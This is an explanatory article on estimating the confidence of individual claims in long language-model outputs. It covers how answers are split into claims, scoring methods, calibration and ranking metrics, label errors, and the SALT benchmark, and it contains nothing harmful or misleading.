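# Estimating the uncertainty of individual claims in long generated text

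## What is a claim-level confidence score?

A claim-level confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely it is that a single statement in a machine-written text is correct. These texts are written by large language models, programs that predict one word, or piece of a word, after another. Their biographies, reports and summaries often mix true and false statements in the same tone, so readers have trouble telling them apart. Claim-level scores are meant to flag the doubtful statements without anyone having to look anything up.

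### One wrong number in a biography

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) includes a short biography of Madonna written by a language model. According to the biography, she is an American singer, songwriter, actress and businesswoman who was born on August 16, 1958, in Bay City, Michigan, has sold over 300 million records, and has won awards including 20 Grammys, a Golden Globe and an Emmy. Madonna has won seven Grammys, and Fadeeva and colleagues identify that number as the biography's error.

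Suppose a program gave this whole text a confidence of 0.85. That might be quite an accurate estimate of how much of the text is true, but a reader would still not know whether to doubt the birthplace, the record sales or the Grammys. The reader would have to either keep every statement or discard the true ones along with the false one.

Asking whether the text contains any error at all doesn't help much either, because the answer would nearly always be yes. In the same study, GPT-3.5-turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, produced 3,875 claims over 100 English biographies, and an automatic checker found 89.4% of the claims supported. That is about 39 claims and four errors per biography. If errors were independent, roughly one biography in 80 would have none, but errors probably cluster, so the true share is likely higher.

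Those results are from 2024 and the models have long been superseded, but newer models still mix correct and incorrect claims. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on biographies of a different set of people. Between 65% and 79% of the claims were correct, depending on the model.

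### Claims, confidence and uncertainty

A claim, or atomic claim, is a short statement of one piece of information that a person could check on its own. The sentence about Madonna's birth contains at least two claims, a date and a place. Measured accuracy depends heavily on the size of the unit. Bouchard and colleagues found that 72% of the claims in the biographies by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were correct, but only 46% of the sentences were, presumably because one false detail makes the whole sentence incorrect.

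Confidence is a score for how likely a claim is to be correct, and uncertainty is its opposite. Many papers convert freely between the two. Fadeeva and colleagues, for instance, compute a probability, subtract it from one and report the result as uncertainty. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish them more strictly in the survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. They define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions, which has no right answer to compare it with, while confidence concerns whether a particular prediction is correct. Scores for claims are confidence in this stricter sense too, since researchers judge them by whether the claims are true.

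The usual procedure has three steps, which Bouchard and colleagues set out formally:

1. Divide the text $y$ into claims $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Another language model generally does this, and it need not be the one that wrote the text.
2. Give each claim a confidence $c(s_i; E)$ between 0 and 1 on the basis of some evidence $E$. A program can then flag every claim whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold.
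3. If wanted, combine the claim scores into one passage-level score, or drop the low-scoring claims and rebuild the text from the rest.

Fadeeva and colleagues stop after the second step and go back to the original wording. Their program matches each claim to the words it came from and highlights those words if the claim looks unreliable. A word that belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable claim stays unmarked. The matching sometimes fails, as it did for around 5% of the claims from Vicuna 13b, one of the models they used.

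### What there is to go on

A program scores a claim using the prompt, the text and usually the model that wrote the text, which it can run again. It has no reference answer or search engine, whereas fact-checking compares a claim with outside evidence. FActScore, the checker behind the 89.4% above, looks claims up in Wikipedia. Such a checker depends on how complete its source is, and somebody has to store and search that source. A confidence score avoids both problems, but the model's own flaws can make it wrong. The model may repeat a falsehood from its training data with high confidence, and it has no information about events after its training. Liang and colleagues describe a mathematics question to which a small model gave the same wrong answer each time they sampled it.

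Fact-checkers also make mistakes, so looking claims up is not necessarily more accurate than using a confidence score. On 100 claims checked by hand, the method of Fadeeva and colleagues separated true from false slightly better than FActScore did. Because the claims were so few and all came from one 2023 model, the result is stronger evidence that the two methods are comparable than that Fadeeva's is superior.

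The evidence for a score can come from four places.

Token probabilities are the probabilities the model gave to the words, or word pieces, that it wrote. If "20" received a probability of 0.3 before "Grammy Awards", the model gave the remaining 0.7 to other continuations, some of which may have been other numbers. The simplest score multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a claim. This requires almost no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities. But the score can easily be misleading, since a word can be improbable merely because a synonym would have worked equally well. In the Madonna biography, this simple score highlights a correct claim, whereas the refined version that Fadeeva and colleagues propose highlights the claim about the Grammys.

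Sampled responses are further answers from the same model to the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of words. For example, ten more biographies of Madonna might all give 1958 as her birth year but differ on her Grammys, which is a reason to doubt the original claim about her Grammys. This method requires the model to write the biography several times.

The most direct way to score a claim is to show it to the model and ask whether it is true, or how likely it is to be true, as a percentage. A common variant, P(True), uses the probability that the model's reply begins with the word "True". Asking requires a second run of the model, and the reply may not draw on better knowledge than the original text did.

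A model's internal states are the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it predicts each word. They can contain information that doesn't appear in the text. Researchers usually extract this information by training a probe, a small classifier, on the states that accompany claims already labelled true or false. Running the trained probe takes little compute, but somebody has to supply the labels, and a probe trained on biographies may not work well on medical advice.

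Liang and colleagues report much the same division from an earlier survey by Shorinwa and colleagues, so it is fairly standard, though the categories can overlap. P(True), for example, involves prompting the model for a statement and then reading a token probability.

### Access to the model, and what an NLI model returns

White-box methods read the model's probabilities or internal states. Black-box methods use only its text, so anyone who can send a prompt can use sampled responses or the model's stated confidence. White-box access can be partial, and it depends on the service as much as on the model. OpenAI's interface gave Fadeeva and colleagues at most five alternatives for each token when they wanted ten, and they suspect that this weakened their results for GPT-3.5-turbo. Bouchard and colleagues got no probabilities for Llama 4 Maverick through the interface they used, even though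 Meta publishes that model's weights.

Methods of both kinds often use a natural language inference (NLI) model to check whether two texts agree. This classifier takes a pair of texts and returns the probabilities of entailment (the second must be true if the first is), contradiction (the second must be false if the first is true), and neutral (anything else). The order matters, because "Madonna was born in Bay City, Michigan" entails "Madonna was born in Michigan", but the reverse pair is neutral. "Madonna has won seven Grammy Awards" contradicts the claim that she has won 20, if "seven" is read in the ordinary way as exactly seven.

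An NLI model estimates how two texts relate, not whether either is true, so two false biographies can entail each other. Its output can also be turned into a score in several ways, and Bouchard and colleagues compare three formulas. Suppose a second biography hardly mentions awards, and the NLI model returns 0.1 for entailment, 0.2 for contradiction and 0.7 for neutral. The entailment probability alone gives 0.1, one minus the contradiction probability gives 0.8, and entailment as a share of entailment plus contradiction gives 0.33. The method's designer therefore has to decide whether a lack of relevant information should lower the score.

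### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good at ranking, which means it puts correct claims above incorrect ones, or it can be well calibrated, which means its values are accurate as probabilities. For example, about 80% of the claims with a calibrated confidence of 0.8 are correct. Ranking is enough to highlight the most doubtful tenth of a text, but calibration matters when someone reads the number itself or compares it with a number from another method.

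The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{incorrect}}\Big(\mathbb{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[c_i=c_j]\Big)$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect claims. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

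Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. One sorts the claims into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of correct claims and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one:

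$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$$

For both of these measures lower is better. The Brier score responds to ranking and calibration together.

Six claims from the Madonna biography are enough to calculate all three. The confidences in the table are invented, and the ECE uses two bins, one for confidences below 0.5 and one for confidences of 0.5 or higher.

| Claim | Correct? | Uneven scores | Low scores | Flat scores |
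|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is an American singer | yes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| She was born on August 16, 1958 | yes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| She was born in Bay City, Michigan | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| She has sold over 300 million records | yes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| She has won a Golden Globe | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| She has won 20 Grammys | no | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
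| **ECE** | | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.137 | 0.485 | 0.139 |

For the uneven scores, the correct claim has the higher confidence in four of the five pairs of a correct and an incorrect claim, so the AUROC is 4/5. The upper bin holds five claims with an average confidence of 0.8, and four of them are correct, so its gap is zero even though it contains the false claim. The lower bin holds only the claim about record sales, which is correct but has a confidence of 0.4, so its gap is 0.6. Weighting that gap by the bin's share of the claims, one sixth, gives an ECE of 0.10. The squared differences between confidence and correctness add up to 0.82, and dividing by six gives a Brier score of about 0.14. When there are few claims, the ECE depends heavily on the bins. With ten bins instead of two, the same six scores would have an ECE of 0.30.

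The low scores rank the claims perfectly, with the false claim about the Grammys last. But their average is 0.22 while five of the six claims are correct, so anyone who took them as probabilities would reject the whole biography. Given enough labelled claims, one can learn a rule that raises the scores without changing their order. Fadeeva and colleagues, who did not measure calibration, point out that their scores can be rescaled in this way. The flat scores give every claim 5/6, the exact share of correct claims, so they are perfectly calibrated, but no rescaling can separate the false claim from the others. Their Brier score is still almost as good as that of the uneven scores, which contain some information.

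Real scores show the same split. For the Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies, Bouchard and colleagues computed a confidence score from the average probability that a sampled response entails the claim, which had an AUROC of 0.79, an ECE of 0.12 and a Brier score of 0.18. Another of their scores applies PageRank, a measure of how central a point is in a network, to a network linking claims to the responses that contain them. Its AUROC was nearly as good at 0.77, but its ECE was 0.71 and its Brier score 0.70. This is probably because PageRank values over a whole network add up to one, so with many claims each value is close to zero. When every score is near zero, the ECE and Brier score both roughly equal the share of correct claims, here 72%.

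The better-looking Brier score of 0.18 also warrants some caution, because giving every claim a score of 0.72, without distinguishing true claims from false ones, would have achieved 0.20. The margin is narrow partly because the entailment score is imperfectly calibrated. The AUROC of 0.79 is clearer evidence that the entailment score carries information about individual claims.

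## How is a long answer divided into claims?

A program can only score the claims it has extracted, so the splitting step determines which statements get a confidence score and how many there are. A language model does the splitting, and its prompt is often based on the one that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) wrote for their fact-checker, *FActScore*.

### Splitting one sentence

FActScore handles an answer sentence by sentence:

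1. A program cuts the answer into sentences.
2. It builds a prompt for each sentence, starting with eight worked examples. Each example consists of the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts", a sentence, and a list of the facts in it.
3. The prompt ends with the same instruction and the new sentence. The language model continues with a list in the same style, and each line becomes a claim.

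One of the worked examples is about the astronaut Michael Collins. Its sentence gives his date of birth, calls him a retired American astronaut and test pilot, and adds that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. The list has eight claims, shortened slightly here:

- Collins was born on October 31, 1930.
- Collins is retired.
- Collins is an American.
- Collins was an astronaut.
- Collins was a test pilot.
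- Collins was the Command Module Pilot.
- Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11.
- Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969.

If the sentence had given the year as 1968, only the last claim would be false. But the last three claims overlap, since each repeats the one before and adds a detail, so if the sentence had named Apollo 12, one mistake would have made two claims false. Min and colleagues told their human checkers to judge such claims only by the detail they add. A program that scores every claim separately doesn't do this unless its designer builds it in.

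Bouchard and colleagues used a later version of this prompt, which still contains the Collins example. They gave the whole answer at once to Gemini 2.5 Flash to split into claims, with instructions to replace pronouns with names and to write "NONE" where there was no fact to extract.

### Claims that don't survive on their own

When a model splits an answer into claims one sentence at a time, it often lacks the context to resolve pronouns such as "he". One of FActScore's worked examples contains the claim "He made his acting debut in the film", which identifies neither the man nor the film. A reader can usually guess the man if the answer is a biography, but not if it is a report about several people.

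A lost qualifier is harder to notice because the claim still looks complete. Another worked example describes Collins as the back-up Command Module Pilot for Gemini 7, but one of the claims drawn from it omits "back-up". Human editors revised these examples and missed the error. Low confidence in that claim would be correct, but it would count against the original sentence, which does not make the claim.

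One remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. In *Molecular Facts* (2024), Gunjal and Durrett propose doing this while adding as little as possible, because any added detail could itself be false. Even with an instruction to avoid pronouns, some claims still depend on context. Bouchard and colleagues read 410 claims from 15 answers and found 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text.

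Claims can also be too small to check. FActScore's examples include "He is successful", extracted from a sentence about a successful producer, which can't be checked without knowing what he succeeded at. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested a splitter that relies on grammatical analysis. It did worse, turning a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". Rigid templates cause similar problems. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that sorting a claim's content into fixed slots (who, what, when and so on) lowered fact-checking accuracy, and that using ordinary atomic claims instead recovered most of the loss on short claims.

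The best claim size may depend on the program that checks the claims. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), checkers do not perform best on claims of the size that a fixed prompt produces. The paper trains a small model to decide how far to split an answer for a given checker. If the answer is split too little, a checker may accept a compound claim on evidence for only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this error repeatedly.

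### Opinions, inventions and padding

A splitter that extracts "facts" from every sentence will also extract opinions. For example, one of the statements that Min and colleagues collected calls the actor Chadwick Boseman a pioneer. Wikipedia quotes a critic who thought so, but it is unclear whether that makes the statement correct. Subjective statements accounted for about a fifth of the disagreements between the study's human checkers. VeriScore, a 2024 successor to FActScore, extracts only verifiable claims. Bouchard and colleagues extract all claims and then have a model label each one objective or subjective, so that they can drop the subjective ones. With both methods, the dropped statements stay in the answer without a confidence score, and the missing score doesn't mean that they were judged correct.

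Splitters sometimes produce claims that the original text doesn't make. The grammar-based splitter, for example, produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about John Nash's education. Wanner and colleagues recommend checking every claim against the sentence it came from and dropping those the sentence doesn't support. This check can remove invented claims but can't recover omitted ones. Omissions seem to be rare, at least with recent models. Bouchard and colleagues found three missing claims in the 15 answers they audited, and only one claim that misstated the answer.

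Ambiguous sentences probably lead the splitter to invent claims, because it has to choose a reading that the writer may not have intended. Claimify, a method by Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), leaves out such sentences if the context doesn't settle their meaning. That seems right when false alarms are a serious problem, but an ambiguous sentence may be the one a reader needs a warning about.

The last problem is that some claims add little information. In one of FActScore's examples, a sentence about the four teams a player named McCoy played for during his professional career becomes eight claims, because each team appears once with the words "during his professional career" and once without. Another example includes the claim that Taylor Swift is an artist, which is true but hardly the point of the sentence.

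Padding matters because FActScore gives every claim equal weight. Five of the six claims in the Madonna table above are correct, or 83%. If a splitter added "A Grammy is an award" and "A Golden Globe is an award", the share of correct claims would rise to 88% without any change to the biography. If both additions had a confidence of 0.95, the AUROC of the uneven scores would also rise, from 0.80 to 0.86, although the scores would be no more useful for finding the error about the Grammys. A 2024 method called Core deals with this by removing repeated and uninformative claims before the rest are counted.

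*VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 text segments and the claims they were split into. Eleven segments had a splitting problem, most often a slight change of meaning. Correcting the splits changed the scores of those segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 over all 120. This is reassuring about recent splitters, but the review judged the splits by the system's own definition of a good split. People may want larger claims than models produce. Min and colleagues' annotators merged the model's claims in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of those.

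### What happens when only the splitting method changes

Wanner and colleagues measured how the method of splitting affects the results of an automatic checker. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models from 2023 or earlier, split the same biographies into claims in several ways, and ran the same checker on each set of claims. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims the original sentence supports | Claims Wikipedia supports (FActScore) |
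|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis added | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| FActScore's examples, different instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| Grammatical analysis, reworded by a model | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| FActScore's example sentences, split more finely | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

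The final column ranges from 24.1% to 35.3% for the same text, almost entirely because of the grammar-based method. The five prompts differ by at most about two points. The finest splits produce more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, but both give 33.0%. Finer splitting apparently divides true and false statements to about the same degree, at least on average.

The grammar-based method also changes how the models rank. GPT-4 ranks first of the 12 under every prompt but third under the grammar-based method, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B, even though Alpaca 65B is much weaker by the other measurements. A poor splitter can therefore change the order of the models as well as lower their scores.

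Wanner and colleagues also found that the worked examples matter more than the instruction. Rewording the instruction hardly changed anything, but splitting the same example sentences more finely added about 11 claims per biography. They prefer this finest method because it has the highest DecompScore, their name for the average number of claims per biography that the original sentences support. A weakness of DecompScore as a measure of quality is that a splitter could raise it by writing every claim twice. They also rely on a close reading of two sentences, where the finest method separated more details than the others, but no method split Alfred Hitchcock's date of death into day, month and year.

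Dropping the claims that the original sentence doesn't support raised the FActScore of every method, for example from 33.0% to 37.2% for the WiCE prompt. Better splits are probably not the main reason. The filter removed only 0.2 of the 20.2 claims per biography, too few to explain a gain of four points if the removed claims were spread evenly across biographies. The data include refusals, in which a model says it has no information about the person. If the filter removed every claim from a refusal, that text would no longer count towards the average, which would rise.

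Other studies test whether splitting makes fact-checking more accurate, with mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and inconsistent changes for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. In *QuanTemp* (2024), a test of claims about numbers, splitting improved performance considerably, though it broke some claims into pieces too small to judge correctly. *Reasoning-CV* (2025), citing *Decomposition Dilemmas* by Hu and colleagues, notes that a bad split can make the final verdict wrong even if the checker judges every piece correctly. Losing the word "back-up" in the Collins example would cause this kind of error.

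*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. Splitting a claim helped when each piece came with its own matching evidence, but it did not improve results on two of the datasets when every piece came with the same evidence for the whole claim. These experiments concern fact-checking, so the findings may not carry over to confidence scores. Still, a method that compares each claim with an entire second biography is closer to the less favourable setup, in which every piece shares the same evidence.

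### Sentences or claims?

The simplest alternative is to score whole sentences, but the same text then looks much less accurate. In the Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies, 72.3% of claims were correct, compared with 46.2% of sentences.

The proportion of correct sentences in an answer depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on how many there are. Suppose an answer has four sentences with five claims each, and six of the 20 claims are false, so that 70% are correct. Half of the sentences are correct if all six false claims are in two of them, but none are if the false claims are spread over all four.

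The real biographies averaged 21.8 claims in 4.4 sentences, or about five claims per sentence. If errors were independent, a sentence would be entirely correct about 20% of the time ($0.723^{4.9}\approx 0.20$). The actual figure is more than twice that, so errors seem to cluster, no doubt partly because overlapping claims tend to be wrong together. Opinions probably lower the actual figure, because Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims but kept every sentence, and their checker can mark a sentence wrong for containing an opinion that Wikipedia doesn't support.

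The claim figure estimates how much of the information is right, and the sentence figure estimates how many sentences a reader could copy without correcting anything, so neither is the true accuracy of the text.

Dividing an answer into sentences takes much less computation than dividing it into claims. Ordinary software can find sentences, whereas claims require at least one more call to a language model, and there are about five times as many claims to score. With ten sampled responses per answer, Bouchard and colleagues needed roughly 250 comparisons for the claims and 50 for the sentences. On one graphics processor, each dataset took 2.5 hours with claims and half an hour with sentences, not counting the time to generate text. Sentences also keep the original wording, so a program can highlight them directly.

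Dividing an answer into claims is worth the extra work when someone wants to find or fix a particular error. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT correct its own biographies using Wikipedia passages. When they also gave it the claims with human labels of true or false, ChatGPT's score for locating errors rose from 43.9 to 63.5 out of 100. Confidence scores would be less accurate than these labels, so they would probably help less. Confidence scores also separated correct from incorrect claims better than they separated correct from incorrect sentences. In the Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies, the best AUROC was 0.80 for claims and 0.68 for sentences.

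Some scoring methods work better with larger units, such as full sentences. One of them turns a statement into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model asked for her profession could give a different correct answer each time. The full sentence lists all five professions, so the question can ask for all of them and have one complete answer.

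## How are claims labelled true or false, and how reliable are the labels?

To compute the AUROC or calibration error of a confidence score, researchers need every claim in the test to be labelled correct or incorrect. Labelling thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so most researchers have a second language model do it with access to an outside source. These labels contain mistakes, which affect every comparison between scores.

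### Where the labels come from

To label a claim, FActScore searches Wikipedia for relevant excerpts, and a language model decides whether they support the claim. Fadeeva and colleagues used ChatGPT to label 12,723 claims from English biographies generated by four models. The only possible labels were "supported" and "not supported", so a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention would normally be counted as false. The label records whether Wikipedia supports the claim, which isn't always the same as whether the claim is true.

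SAFE, a checker that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses web search instead. They also published LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that call for long factual answers. LongFact has no labels for the answers because each model writes its own, so each new set of answers has to be checked. This is slow and expensive. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and calls to a language model.

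To train a detector of false details, Obeso and colleagues labelled spans of the original text rather than rewritten claims. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which could search the web, picked out names, dates, quantities, citations and similar details in each answer. It labelled each span "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and the researchers counted the last two as false. They found that LongFact's questions often drew vague answers, so they wrote LongFact++, which is ten times larger. Most of it is 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, and the rest asks for biographies, references and the facts of court cases.

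Human annotators still label smaller sets. Fadeeva and colleagues needed them for Arabic, Chinese and Russian because FActScore only works in English. Two annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia, and it counted as supported only if both said it was, so every disagreement counted as false. The sets ranged from 100 claims in English to 1,603 in Chinese. GPT-4's Arabic biographies supplied 200 claims, but 92.5% were supported, so any AUROC for that set depends on only 15 false claims.

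### How often the labels are wrong

On the 100 English claims, which came from Vicuna 13b, FActScore agreed with the human labels 77.2% of the time. A program that accepted every claim would have agreed 70.1% of the time, because the annotators found that share of the claims supported. FActScore's AUROC on these claims was 0.72. For a checker with only two possible outputs, the AUROC is the average of the share of true claims it accepts and the share of false claims it rejects. Together with the agreement rate, this implies that FActScore accepted about 85% of the true claims but rejected only about 59% of the false ones. These figures are rough, since with 100 claims the margin of error on the agreement rate alone is about eight points either way.

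FActScore wrongly rejected the claim that Ray Charles incorporated elements of Latin music into his sound, although Wikipedia describes "What'd I Say" as a combination of gospel, jazz, blues and Latin music. It also wrongly accepted the claim that Van Gogh was a pastor, although the annotators pointed out that he failed the theology entrance exam. Fadeeva and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes gets the answer wrong even when it has the evidence. In other cases, the excerpt may lack the relevant detail, or the article may express it in different words or over several sentences.

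The human labels are also open to question. The annotators marked "Sagan was a prolific writer" as false, but the Wikipedia sentence cited as evidence only introduces him as an astronomer and science communicator, which doesn't contradict the claim. Some of the disagreement probably comes from vague claims like this one, for which neither label is clearly right.

To audit their web-search labels, Obeso and colleagues had a person independently check 50 spans, and the person agreed with the labels in 84% of cases. For a larger test, they used language models to reword Wikipedia passages as dialogue and then insert false details, such as wrong dates, at recorded places. In 100 of these texts, the web-search annotator found 729 of the 904 planted errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It never labelled a planted error as supported. The 175 errors it missed received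 no label because it had not picked out the spans containing them. Obeso and colleagues caution that natural errors may be harder to find, because material from Wikipedia is easy to look up.

A false alarm rate of 15.8% can make a large share of the "false" labels wrong, because true details usually outnumber false ones. Suppose an answer contains 80 true details and 20 false ones. At the audited rates, the annotator would label about 16 of the false details and 13 of the true ones as false. About 44% of the details labelled false would therefore be true.

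As a further check, Obeso and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 answers. The measured AUROC of their detectors rose by only about 0.01, so the labels don't seem to depend much on which of the two models produces them. But both models come from the same company and could easily make the same mistakes.

### The effect of random label errors on AUROC

Suppose a fraction $a$ of the claims labelled false are true, and a fraction $b$ of the claims labelled true are false. Suppose also that these mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence score. For a claim labelled true and a claim labelled false, there are three cases:

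- Both labels are right, with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. The score then puts the pair in the labelled order with probability $A$, its real AUROC.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability $ab$. The chance of the labelled order is then $1-A$.
- One label is wrong, so both claims are really true or both are really false. The order is then a coin toss.

Adding these up gives the AUROC that a researcher would observe:

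$$A_{\text{obs}}=(1-a)(1-b)A+ab(1-A)+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b)+b(1-a)\big]=0.5+(1-a-b)(A-0.5)$$

With $a=0.20$ and $b=0.05$, a real AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.725. With $a=0.44$, as in the example above, and $b=0$, it appears as 0.67.

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) derive an equivalent result for tests with equal numbers of correct and incorrect items. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect uncertainty score has a measured AUROC of 0.90, while one that is no better than guessing stays at 0.5, so the best methods lose the most. Random label errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so on average they don't change the order of the methods. But they narrow the gaps, so it takes more claims to tell two good methods apart.

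The assumption that the mistakes are unrelated to the score is doubtful, and the FActScore audit allows a rough test of it. The shares of 85% and 59% correspond to $a\approx0.37$ and $b\approx0.17$. With these values, the formula predicts that the AUROC of Fadeeva and colleagues' method should drop from 0.78 against the human labels to about 0.63 against FActScore's labels, but it dropped only to 0.74. The four other scores they tested lost between 0.01 and 0.04, while the formula predicts losses of 0.08 to 0.10.

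With so few claims, this could partly be chance, but the obvious explanation is that FActScore and the confidence scores tend to be wrong about the same claims. Fadeeva and colleagues print five examples in which FActScore and the annotators disagree. In all five, the paper's confidence score agrees with FActScore. For instance, an obscure but true detail may be missing from the Wikipedia excerpt and also have a low probability under the model.

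### When the labeller and the score share a bias

Labelling mistakes that correlate with the uncertainty score are worse than random ones because they can make a bad score look good. Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that any bias shared by the score and the labeller shifts the AUROC systematically and can favour some methods over others. Their main example is length bias, which they consider the most severe case and say already affects benchmarks.

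In an invented example, a test has 100 short claims and 100 long ones, and 80 of each are true. A score that gives every short claim high confidence and every long claim low confidence can't separate true claims from false ones, so its real AUROC is 0.5. The labeller wrongly labels 20 of the true long claims as false, perhaps because they contain more details to look up, and makes no other mistakes. The claims labelled true are then 80 short and 60 long ones, and those labelled false are 20 short and 40 long ones. Against these labels, the length-based score has an AUROC of 0.62. A score that ignores length and has a real AUROC of 0.65 would get only 0.60, so the test would rank it below the useless one.

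Only a tenth of the labels are wrong in this example, and a larger test with the same labeller would give the same result. According to Amit and colleagues, when there are equal numbers of correct and incorrect items, mislabelling 10% of them can change the AUROC by at most about 0.20, though a change that large is possible even for a mediocre score.

Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style, which are harder to measure than length, could have a similar effect when one language model judges the answers and a model also states its own confidence. A claim's obscurity could have this effect too. Obeso and colleagues told their annotator to be sceptical of highly specific or obscure claims and to choose "Insufficient Information" when in doubt, and they then counted that label as false. This instruction makes sense for catching invented claims, but it probably also causes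 many true but obscure claims to be labelled false. That would make any score that is low for obscure claims in general look better than it is.

### SALT, a test without a labeller

Amit and colleagues avoid the problem by setting tasks for which a program can compute the one correct answer in advance. Their benchmark, SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), appeared in July 2026. Its main results cover six tasks:

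| Task | What the model has to write | Questions | Units | Units per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 148 | 1,934 | 13 |
| First-order logic | Every variable whose truth value follows from the given formulas | 400 | 8,410 | 21 |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 | 3 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 | 29 |
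| DNA translation | The complementary letter for each letter of a DNA string | 300 | 28,972 | 97 |
| Words collection | All words of one kind in a passage, such as colours, in order | 300 | 6,000 | 20 |

Units take the place of claims. A unit is the smallest part of the answer that means something by itself, such as one matrix entry or one DNA letter. A program splits the model's final answer into units at the commas or spaces, and marks each unit correct only if it exactly matches the unit in the same position in the correct answer. A program also generates the questions, so their number is unlimited and models cannot have memorised them.

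More than half of the units come from the DNA task, so Amit and colleagues compute each measure per task and then average the results. They tested over 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models struggled with even the simple tasks when outputs were long. The DNA task needs only a fixed rule (A pairs with T, and C with G), but on average the models got 37.8% of the letters right. Amit and colleagues also altered parts of the DNA answers to study how earlier errors affect later ones.

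The confidence scores in these tests come from token probabilities or from asking the model. The study doesn't cover sampled responses or probes, so its negative results don't extend to them.

### Ranking across texts and within one text

SALT's results include two kinds of AUROC. Pooled AUROC, which Amit and colleagues call macro-AUROC, compares correct and incorrect units from all answers. Within-text AUROC, or micro-AUROC, compares only units from the same answer.

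Pooled and within-text AUROC can differ greatly. Suppose a model writes about a famous person and gets nine claims out of ten right, then writes about an obscure person and gets two out of ten right. A score gives every claim in the first text 0.9 and every claim in the second 0.3. It can't separate true claims from false ones within either text, so its within-text AUROC is 0.5. Its AUROC pooled over both texts is 0.85, because most of the correct claims are in the first text and most of the incorrect ones are in the second. A reader could use such a score to decide which biography to distrust, but not which sentence. Only the within-text figure is relevant to judging a single claim, such as the number of Grammys in Madonna's biography.

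For single units in SALT, many models have a within-text AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. An AUROC of 0.45 is slightly worse than guessing, and at 0.7 the score still misorders three in ten pairs of a correct and an incorrect unit. Label errors cannot explain these low values, because the program that labels the units has the correct answers.

The pooled AUROC is clearly higher for whole lines, such as matrix rows, than for single units. Bouchard and colleagues found the reverse for biographies, where the best score separated true from false better for claims than for sentences. The studies differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the opposite results. For example, a SALT unit can be a single letter with only one or two token probabilities, whereas a biography claim is a full statement that a program can compare with other sampled biographies.

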